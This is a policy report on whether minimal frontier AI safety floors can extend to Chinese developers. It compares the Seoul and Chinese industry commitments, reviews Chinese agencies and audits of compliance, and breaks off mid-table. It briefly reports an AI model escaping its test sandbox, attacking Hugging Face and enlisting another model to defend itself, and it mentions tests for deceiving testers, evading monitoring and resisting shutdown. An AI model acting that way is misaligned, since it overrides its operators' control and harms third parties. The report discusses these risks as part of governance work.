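# Extending Frontier Safety Floors to Chinese AI Developers

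## What a safety floor is and who in China would have to meet it

A safety floor is a minimum set of precautions that every frontier developer keeps, whatever its rivals do beyond that minimum. Frontier developers are the companies and laboratories that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and most of them are in the United States or China. A company can adopt a precaution on its own, but the precaution becomes part of a floor when its competitors keep it too. A floor that covers only American companies therefore leaves out a large part of the competition.

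Without a safety floor, a company that tests its model before release can lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies finish training equally capable models in the same week. One spends eight weeks testing whether its model can help someone build a weapon or can escape its operators' control. The other starts selling its model immediately. If both models are harmless, the careful company has lost eight weeks of sales and learned only that it could have released its model sooner. If one is dangerous, much of the harm falls on outsiders, so the market does little to reward testing. A common rule removes the disadvantage of testing, but each company would still gain by skipping the tests while the other does them.

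An eight-week delay may matter less than the example suggests. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, includes the view that Beijing, in pursuing openness, rejects the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly contrasts American companies, which pursue closed, highly secured systems, with Chinese ones, which spread cheap models that anyone can download. But Chinese companies also compete with each other for customers at home. When DeepSeek offered a new model at a steep discount in September 2026, the shares of MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba plummeted in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. A Chinese developer that holds a model back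 therefore has to worry about domestic rivals as well as American ones.

Each country could perhaps leave ordinary product safety to its own regulators, but the risks from misaligned AI are harder to contain within one country. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and loss of control occurs when it acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Such a system could attack computers in any country it can reach over a network. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and its nationality made no difference to the attack. Graylin and colleagues recount that it used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to help defend itself after an American model refused.

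Prominent Chinese scientists have accepted this reasoning for some years. Several signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, 2025). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects later warnings of the same kind. The developers' position is different, as discussed below.

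### What a minimal floor would contain

No instrument that binds both countries fixes the contents of a floor. A minimal one would have six parts:

- Tests for dangerous capabilities and for loss of control. The first sort measures how much a model helps with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second looks for deception of testers, evasion of monitoring and resistance to shutdown.
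- Thresholds, which the developer writes down before it tests. A threshold is the result at which ordinary safeguards no longer suffice.
- A duty to hold back. Above a threshold the developer neither releases the model nor trains it further until new safeguards bring the risk down.
- Security of weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.
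- Monitoring of internal use. Developers put new models to work inside the company before any release, and a system that escapes at that stage has escaped all the same.
- Incident reports, to a regulator at home and, in a floor that spans two countries, to the other side.

The third part, the duty to hold back, is the most demanding. Tests take staff and computing time, but only this duty can make a developer lose its place in the market. Without it, nobody has to act on the test results. The parts also differ in how much outsiders can observe. Anyone can see a release, but hardly anyone outside the company can see what it does with a model it has not released or how well it guards the weights.

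Some of this is already in writing. In the Seoul commitments, voluntary pledges from May 2024, developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger protective measures. On the Chinese side, Singer and colleagues reprint a February 2025 appeal for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The appeal is addressed to governments and scientists in general and places no duty on any company.

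Chinese developers would probably accept some parts of a safety floor more readily than others. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in Graylin and colleagues, found that the laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. He expects proposals about loss of control to get little support, and sees better prospects for joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI in cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He describes a safety community that has begun to address loss of control and now deserves to be taken seriously. Both accounts could be right if the research institutes have taken up the issue before the companies. That would still be a problem for a safety floor, because the companies train the models, and they care least about loss of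 control, which is the risk that China and other countries most clearly share.

### The developers

Seven Chinese companies matter most here. They differ in whether they release open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone may download, run and modify.

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up now partly in state ownership, publishes its weights and intends to continue. DeepSeek (2026) launched its current main model, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September 2026; the weights carry a licence that permits commercial use, as Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports. A minor update followed in October, and a larger V4.1-Pro was still to come in November.
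- Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed, a departure from earlier Qwen flagships that Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, describes. Smaller versions are to follow.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the open-weight GLM series. It announced GLM-5.2 shortly before the Shanghai conference of July 2026.
- Moonshot followed its open-weight Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to publish the new model's weights by 4 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.
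- MiniMax, which has a stock market listing in Hong Kong, published the weights of its M2 model in October 2025.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept its leading Doubao models closed in 2025 and published the weights of smaller ones.
- Tencent launched Hunyuan 4 in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* lists it, with Moonshot and Alibaba, among the companies that have recently tightened security.

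So "Chinese models are open" is no longer the fair summary it was in 2025. Lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to close their weights, and they attributed Alibaba's choice to business reasons. But Chatham House notes that government agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) had already warned that state support for open weights might not last.

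A safety floor has to work differently for open and closed models. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can quickly withdraw it after discovering a danger. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a floor has to require developers to test an open model before publishing its weights, and to withhold them if the model is too dangerous. However, outsiders can test an open model without permission. If Chinese developers closed their models, they would have more control over them, but foreigners would find it harder to examine them.

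Alibaba and Moonshot have also begun to limit what their models can do. Alibaba said it removed training data aimed at attack skills from Qwen4-Max and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Moonshot said it removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro and aims not to push the frontier of cyber capability with open weights. These are real precautions if the companies took them as described, and they resemble parts of a floor. But so far the only evidence for them is the companies' own statements, and each company chose its own limits.

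### The agencies

No single Chinese body could sign for all seven companies, test their models and punish a breach. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest, as the main regulator of public AI services and the lead author of the country's binding AI rules. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the CAC serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. The CAC oversees TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee that now also writes AI safety standards. For most of the past five years, the CAC has used its powers mainly to keep politically unwelcome content out of AI systems. Over roughly the last two years, it has begun to address cyberattacks, AI agents and other risks.

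The industry ministry, MIIT, heads a separate chain. It co-signs the CAC's AI rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them, often through its think tank and testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* highlights the latest round's tests of coding models, smartphones, development platforms and AI agents. MIIT also guides the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), the industry body through which 17 companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024.

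Of China's AI safety bodies, foreigners are most likely to encounter the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and a year later the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of them. Chinese officials wanted to attend. According to Sheehan, people active in international AI policy told them that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese scientists and policy experts concerned about safety pressed the government to create one, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward. To avoid picking a single winner, the government linked existing institutions in a network, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. CnAISDA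 appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. An early report, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), interpreted it as a bid to join the international network.

CnAISDA's limits stem from its origin. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government, while its members do any testing. It is formally outside the government, but Sheehan heard that it comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency that also coordinates AI policy across ministries. Tsinghua University says CnAISDA now plans to advance research on evaluating frontier models and to promote safety standards, which would make its work more like the British institute's.

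China's AI evaluators seem to lack authority over unreleased models. Triolo judges Shanghai AI Laboratory to be perhaps the most capable evaluator in the country, but finds little public evidence that it can demand access to a model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release. The laboratory also builds frontier models, so it would be evaluating its competitors. Sheehan describes a broader form of this problem, in which the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while those with power often have little experience of such talks or interest in them. An American negotiator who agreed on a floor with CnAISDA would still need the CAC to give it force.

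### How far behind the Chinese models are

The lag, the time by which Chinese models trail the most capable American ones, determines how much developers on both sides would lose by being cautious. With a lag of four months, an American developer could delay a finished model by three months and still release it before an equally capable Chinese one. If it delayed the model by six months, the Chinese model would come out first, unless the Chinese developer took a comparable pause.

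Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. That is a good guide to how soon anyone can download a model as capable as a recent closed leader, but a weaker guide to the Chinese frontier as a whole, because it leaves out closed models such as Qwen4-Max. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Cyber is one of the dangers a floor is meant to catch, but the estimate doesn't cover biology or loss of control. It may also become harder to interpret. Moonshot's filtered K3.1 Pro scored lower on the company's own cyber test than a version without the safeguards, so a wider gap on such tasks could reflect safeguards as easily as weaker capabilities.

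Benchmark scores are not enough to establish how far Chinese models trail American ones. On the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, DeepSeek's October model scored 45 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. Converting that 13-point gap into months requires knowing when an American model first reached 45. The gap also varies by test. Alibaba's own charts put Qwen4-Max 1.5 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark and about 11 points behind it on another, as Stan reports. Comparisons of released models also leave out the models either side is running internally, which a floor would have to cover too.

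A short lag makes Chinese participation more valuable to American developers but leaves them less time to wait for it. This raises the questions of whether the floor can be extended to these seven companies through agencies that each hold only some of the necessary powers, and whether it would hold if neither country could check the other. Sheehan doubts that either government will soon act on a bargain of the form "We do X because you’ve promised to do it too", and the Chinese contacts Graylin met doubted that Washington would honour one.

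## Getting Chinese developers to sign

A Chinese developer can join either of two sets of voluntary safety promises. Three Chinese companies have signed the international Seoul commitments, and 22 had signed the Chinese commitments by January 2026. The two texts overlap a good deal and share some phrases, but only the Seoul signatories promise to stop work on a model they can't make safe.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

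The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, with 16 companies on the list. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. It has eight paragraphs, which fall under three outcomes:

- Companies manage the risks of their frontier models (paragraphs I to V). They assess each model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They set risk thresholds, explain how they will stay below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one.
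- Companies are accountable for keeping these promises (paragraph VI). They assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work.
- Companies are open with outsiders, including governments (paragraphs VII and VIII). They report publicly on what they have done, unless disclosure would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

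Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Such a framework states which risks the company tests for, what thresholds it sets for them, and what it will do if a model reaches one.

In the Seoul text, a threshold is the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. The company has to explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. Suppose a company decides not to tolerate a model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that its new model can do this, the company adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. If safeguards can't bring that risk below the threshold, the company has promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

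This comes close to the duty to hold back in a minimal safety floor. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, so a company that sets them high enough may never have to stop. Under the commitments, signatories should take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. A Chinese signatory would therefore be expected to share its more sensitive findings with Beijing, and could keep them from London and Washington. That makes the commitments easier for a Chinese company to sign, but its American competitors learn less from its signature.

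The definition of frontier AI leaves another gap because it covers only general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A developer whose models trail the leaders by four months could read this literally and claim that the commitments don't apply to it yet. Zhipu, the first Chinese signatory, presumably did not read the definition so strictly, or it would have had little reason to sign.

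### Who signed Seoul and who stayed out

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. British officials were keen to advertise its signature. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) mentions China in its opening lines and quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, on the responsibility of building artificial general intelligence.

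MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined on 7 February 2025 along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). The French summit began three days later, so they had almost no time to publish their safety frameworks by the deadline. They brought the list to 20 companies, and CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, gives the same total for September 2025. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not joined by then.

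The people behind the Seoul commitments wanted more Chinese companies to sign. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer doesn't name the companies or say why they declined, and he cautions that they may still have been interested. Any explanation of why they declined is therefore an inference.

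The companies may have wanted a Chinese text first. Singer observes that a basic governance idea needs traceable Chinese roots to stay legitimate in China, and in May 2024 the Seoul commitments had no Chinese counterpart. If this was the main obstacle, the Chinese commitments of December 2024 should have removed it. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul text two months later, but the larger companies didn't.

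The companies may also have objected to the red lines. Singer suggests that these could look too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. He offers this as a reason why the Chinese text has no red lines, but it would equally explain why a large company avoided the Seoul text. This explanation fits the record after December 2024 better than the wish for a Chinese text does, though some companies may simply have seen no benefit in signing a second text.

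### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

CAICT drafted the Chinese commitments and released them through AIIA. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has an English text and lists the 17 signatories. They include six of the seven Chinese developers that matter most for a safety floor: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other signatories are 01.AI, 360, Ant, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.

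Moonshot is missing. It signed neither the Seoul text nor the Chinese one in 2024.

The companies gave six undertakings:

1. They put a leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams and manage risk throughout development and deployment. They also define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate safety measures when they release models as open source.
2. They red-team each model before releasing or updating it, which means that specialists attack the model to find its weaknesses. For large models, they give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
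3. They protect their data. This includes detecting data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data, and restricting access to users' information.
4. They secure the hardware and software that run their AI systems, stage regular mock break-ins and prepare a response to security incidents.
5. They disclose their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
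6. They study the risks of new applications, such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and AI systems with physical bodies. These risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements".

The table compares the two texts by subject.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones |
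| Risk limits | Thresholds for intolerable severe risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines, with no definition |
| Duty to stop | No development or deployment if risk stays above the threshold | None |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release or update, with a focus on reliability and ordinary fields of use |
| Responsibility inside the company | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | A safety leader and specialist teams |
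| Data | No separate clause on training data | Protection against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Monitoring, mock break-ins and incident response; no mention of weights |
| Publication | A safety framework by a fixed date, then public reports on how the company applies it | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks; no framework and no date |
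| Outside scrutiny | An account of any role that outsiders play in assessment | General "oversight of all stakeholders" |
| Open-source release | No separate clause | Appropriate safety measures |
| Research | Priority for the risks that frontier AI poses to society | Risks of new applications, including agents |

Singer concludes from similarities between the texts, including some identical language, that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. But the table also supports his observation that the Chinese commitments lack the red lines. Their nearest equivalent is the undertaking to define baselines. A company could treat its baseline as a threshold, but the text doesn't require it to do so, or to hold back a model that fails to meet the baseline.

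A company that has signed only the Chinese commitments might not discover that its model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, because the tests it promised to prioritise concern reasoning, reliability and fields such as healthcare and finance. If it did discover the danger, it would have to follow its own procedure for reducing risk and inform the public. It could then release the model without breaking any of the six undertakings, whereas a Seoul signatory with a threshold for biological weapons could not release it without breaking the Seoul commitments.

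The Chinese text is stronger in other places. It has a clause on open-source release, which the Seoul text lacks, and this matters because several of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The clause is too vague to settle when a company should withhold its weights, but it at least makes open release a safety question. The Chinese undertakings on data and infrastructure are also more detailed than anything in the Seoul text, but they mostly protect users and the company's own systems, whereas a safety floor is chiefly meant to protect outsiders from the model.

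### The July 2025 revision

CAICT and its partners released a new version, called the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) gives the Chinese and English texts side by side. The first five commitments stayed essentially the same, but CAICT rewrote the sixth and added a seventh.

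The new sixth undertaking commits companies to assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and preventing abuse in high-risk scenarios. This is the closest the Chinese commitments come to the severe risks in the Seoul text. However, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a conference recap by a Beijing AI safety organisation, notes that nobody defined these risks. CAICT could have done so. Its president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

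Concordia AI notes that the revision also dropped the references to agents and embodied AI from the sixth undertaking. A comparison of the English texts shows that it removed the phrase "uncontrollable elements" as well, which was the only hint of loss of control in the 2024 version. So the revised text is somewhat stronger on misuse by people and weaker on systems that escape their operators. Graylin found similar priorities at Chinese laboratories a year later.

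A lack of Chinese examples is unlikely to explain why the revised commitments for companies contain no thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped release the commitments, published its own risk management framework with Concordia AI around the time of the same conference. That framework sets thresholds, in the form of red lines and early warning indicators, for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and other dangers.

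In the new seventh undertaking, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and to exchange experience and best practices in identifying, assessing and reducing risk. They also promise public education and training, to help close the gap between countries in access to AI. A company could meet this undertaking by sending speakers to conferences, without sharing test results with foreigners or letting them examine a model.

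The signatories of the revised text are less clear than those of the original. It appeared in the name of CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions. Concordia AI reports that a new website for the commitments listed five companies beyond the original 17 (Honor, Qi An-Xin, Sangfor, Vivo and ZTE), for a total of 22. But CAICT counts all 22 as signatories of the December 2024 text and describes the 2025 framework separately. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of commitments, though CAICT's account suggests there may have been no second round of company signatures.

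Before the conference, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China would be how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety in Shanghai and whether concrete commitments followed. The commitments that followed mention frontier risk but are hardly concrete.

### Separate promises about agents

AIIA also produced a narrower set of commitments, on agent safety, which 13 Chinese companies signed in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI does not name the companies or give the clauses, so it is unclear whether any of them accepted a limit on releasing a dangerous agent. At AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February, an industry ministry official listed stronger industry self-regulation among the ministry's priorities, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary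 Meeting in 2026* (2026).

In July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed a further pact, from the China Internet Association, promising to protect personal information when their agents collect and use it, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Chinese companies are evidently willing to sign commitments, and have now done so on safety management, agents and personal data, but the large ones have still not signed a public promise to stop.

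### One global text or parallel national texts

Singer argues that a parallel text can make a common one easier to reach. He writes that China often launches a domestic version of an international initiative, in the Communist Party's own vocabulary, before it joins the international version. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI summit in November 2023. If this pattern held, the Chinese commitments would make it easier for companies to sign the Seoul ones later.

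He also sees the Chinese commitments as a possible forerunner of regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. Regulators later built on this work in their rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary promise backed by the industry ministry may therefore put more pressure on a Chinese company than the word "voluntary" suggests.

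Events since Singer wrote in January 2025 give limited support to the prediction about convergence. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments within two weeks, but no other Chinese company had followed by September. AIIA's partners then revised the Chinese text and left out the thresholds again. The Bletchley precedent is also an imperfect guide, because the Chinese government signed a declaration of principles there, whereas the Seoul text requires a company to promise to give up a product in some circumstances.

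The prediction about regulation has slightly more support. On 8 May 2026, three months after the 13 companies signed the agent commitments, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents, the country's first according to AppSec Adventures' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). This order fits Singer's prediction, but the government might well have acted without any pledge. OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early in 2026, set off a series of official security warnings from February onwards, and Concordia AI credits it with making agent safety a national concern. Pledges also don't always come first, since the July pact on personal data came after the government's policy.

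The Chinese commitments have clauses on teams, testing, data and disclosure, but none on stopping. Even if these pledges do turn into regulation, the rules could have the same omission, which would be a problem for a safety floor. The commitments may also reduce the pressure on companies to sign anything stricter, because they already earn the companies recognition abroad. China Daily reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, highlights the voluntary commitments of the 17 Chinese companies.

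A single global text would avoid this problem. An American developer that delays a model under the Seoul commitments would know that its Chinese competitors had accepted the same duty. With parallel texts, it knows only that they have promised to test their models and manage the risks. But signing the stricter text has not guaranteed stricter conduct. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Insisting on one text would also mean persuading Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek to accept a document they have not yet signed.

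A compromise would be to keep both texts and add one shared clause to the Chinese one. The clause would commit companies to set written thresholds for severe risks and to withhold any model that they could not bring below them. The thresholds need not be identical. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher whom the UK government quotes in its Seoul announcement, asked for thresholds to be "interoperable", which would allow companies to set their own as long as others could compare them. Adding this clause looks more achievable than getting Chinese developers to sign the Seoul text en masse, because CAICT has already revised the Chinese commitments once and could do so again without asking anyone to endorse a foreign document.

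CAICT has shown some signs that it might be open to such a clause. Its January 2026 report advises developers to set criteria for which frontier risks they will accept. It cites the example of OpenAI's framework, which it describes as allowing the company to deploy only models of medium risk or lower. But the same report sums up the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete certain tests before release, and doesn't mention thresholds or stopping. Its example of red lines is Alibaba's list of compliance points, which covers personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. A negotiator who heard CAICT endorse "red lines" would need to ask whether it meant limits on acceptable risk or compliance points like Alibaba's.

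The number of signatures is a poor measure of whether this effort is working. The five companies that joined in 2025 make phones, network equipment and security products, and none of them is a leading developer of frontier models. Moonshot's signature would matter more than all five of theirs. The next revision of the Chinese text will be even more informative. Two versions have already left out thresholds, and CAICT now has a Chinese example to follow. If the next version also leaves them out, the most likely explanation will be that the companies or their regulators don't want a duty to stop.

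## Checking whether Chinese signatories did what they promised

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments appears to have published the safety framework it promised. It is harder to say whether Alibaba and DeepSeek have kept the Chinese commitments, because a company can keep or break most of them without producing any public evidence.

### How to audit a promise from public documents

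An outsider can audit a voluntary promise clause by clause, working out what document would exist if the company had kept each one and then looking for it. The obvious places to look are the company's website, the technical report released with each model, CAICT's website for the Chinese commitments, and Concordia AI's yearly report on the state of AI safety in China, last published in July 2026.

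If a company has promised to red-team every model before release, the right evidence is a test report that names the model, describes what the testers tried, and is dated before the release. A report on last year's model is not enough, and neither is a web page about how much the company values red-teaming, because someone could have written that page without testing anything.

A missing document shows that a company broke its promise only if the company promised to publish it. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework by a certain date, so a company that published nothing by then broke its promise. But a company that promised to stage mock break-ins may do so without telling anyone, so outsiders can't tell from a missing report whether it kept its promise.

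A company can publish a threshold and then ignore it. Public documents can therefore show what a company claims to do and what it has failed to publish, but they rarely show what it actually does.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest public audit that includes Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected the evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded the domains they knew best. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

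| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Signed Seoul | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
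| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | No |

None of the three Chinese companies has published a framework. The reviewers gave them some credit for signing the Chinese commitments, although one dismissed such commitments as generic. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little more credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI published a framework but received only a D, partly because nothing in it ties crossing a threshold to a release decision. So a company can keep the Seoul promise to publish a framework even if that framework would contribute little to a safety floor.

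Mistral, a French company, signed the Seoul commitments and has not published a framework either, so this failure is not unique to Chinese companies. Five of the seven Seoul signatories in the table have published frameworks, none of them Chinese, and several of the five have since weakened their pledges to pause.

The overall scores are a poor measure of whether companies kept their promises because they also cover matters such as watermarking, military contracts and performance on safety benchmarks. One indicator even credits companies whose leaders endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Reviewers chose their own weights within each domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is therefore meaningless, though the 1.78 difference between Anthropic and Z.ai is too large to dismiss for the same reasons.

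Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Z.ai has fallen from a D to a D- and DeepSeek from a D to an F. But the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions, so the lower grades may not mean the companies became less careful.

A more serious limitation is that the Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public evidence. It acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice and can't verify what companies say. A developer that shares its test results only with a Chinese regulator would look much like one that runs no tests. The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but it couldn't give them unpublished test results. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey.

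The evidence is also ageing, because it covers GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and all three companies have since released newer models. The index does not include MiniMax, 01.AI, Moonshot, ByteDance or Tencent.

These limitations matter much less for the finding about frameworks. The signatories promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and one that outsiders can't find doesn't fulfil that promise.

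### Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI under the Seoul commitments

The evidence against Z.ai is strong because it comes from the company itself. The index's entry on the Seoul commitments lists Z.ai as having signed without publishing a framework, and Z.ai said in its survey response that it had no official framework yet. The deadline passed almost 16 months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The table shows the result for each of the main Seoul promises.

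| Promise | Document that would prove it | What is public about Z.ai | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the severe risks of each model | A dated test report for each model | Reviewers found little of substance and gave an F for risk assessment | Little evidence |
| Set thresholds and explain how to stay below them | A list of thresholds, with reasons and examples | No published framework | No evidence |
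| Decide in advance what to do at a threshold, including when to stop | A written procedure that says who decides | No published framework | No evidence |
| Assign responsibility and enough resources | A named leader, a description of the team and staff numbers | A Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, but no clear governance structure | Partly kept |
| Publish a framework before the French summit | The framework | Z.ai says it has none | Broken |

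Z.ai has committed staff to its Safety Center, but the center covers only part of what the company promised. The survey asked companies to separate work on the immediate safety of their products from longer-term research. Z.ai described only the first kind, which includes safety filters and preventing jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions). This work helps against misuse but does little to show whether a future model would deceive its testers or resist shutdown.

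In October 2025, Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, personally signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. But the company has not said publicly what would make it stop work on its next model.

A shortage of computing power is not a convincing excuse for the missing framework. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that American export controls leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. That could help explain why Z.ai has published so little about dangerous capabilities, because good tests need computing power and skilled staff. But writing down thresholds and naming the person who can stop a release takes almost no computing power. Z.ai could publish those parts now and say which tests it doesn't yet have the resources to run.

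Much less is known about MiniMax and 01.AI. They signed so close to the deadline that missing it is weak evidence of their intentions. The main evidence against them is the later finding by AI Frontiers that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The article describes compliance around the world as patchy but doesn't specify which documents its authors looked for. The AI Safety Index, the most thorough recent audit, doesn't cover either company. The fairest conclusion is that neither had kept its promises by the second half of 2025, and that someone needs to check again.

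### DeepSeek and Alibaba under the Chinese commitments

DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so they did not break a promise by failing to publish a safety framework. The AI Safety Index gives them low grades for not publishing one, which is right if the question is how safe they are. But an audit of their promises has to use the Chinese text of December 2024, which requires much less. The table uses that text's six undertakings.

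| Undertaking | Document that would prove it | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leader, specialist teams and risk baselines | A named leader, a description of the team and written baselines | Safety teams for the Qwen models and for the wider company; a list of compliance points | No published framework; no credit from reviewers for a safety team |
| Red-teaming before each release | A dated test report | F for risk assessment, but more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour | F for risk assessment |
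| Data protection | An audit report | No clear answer | No clear answer |
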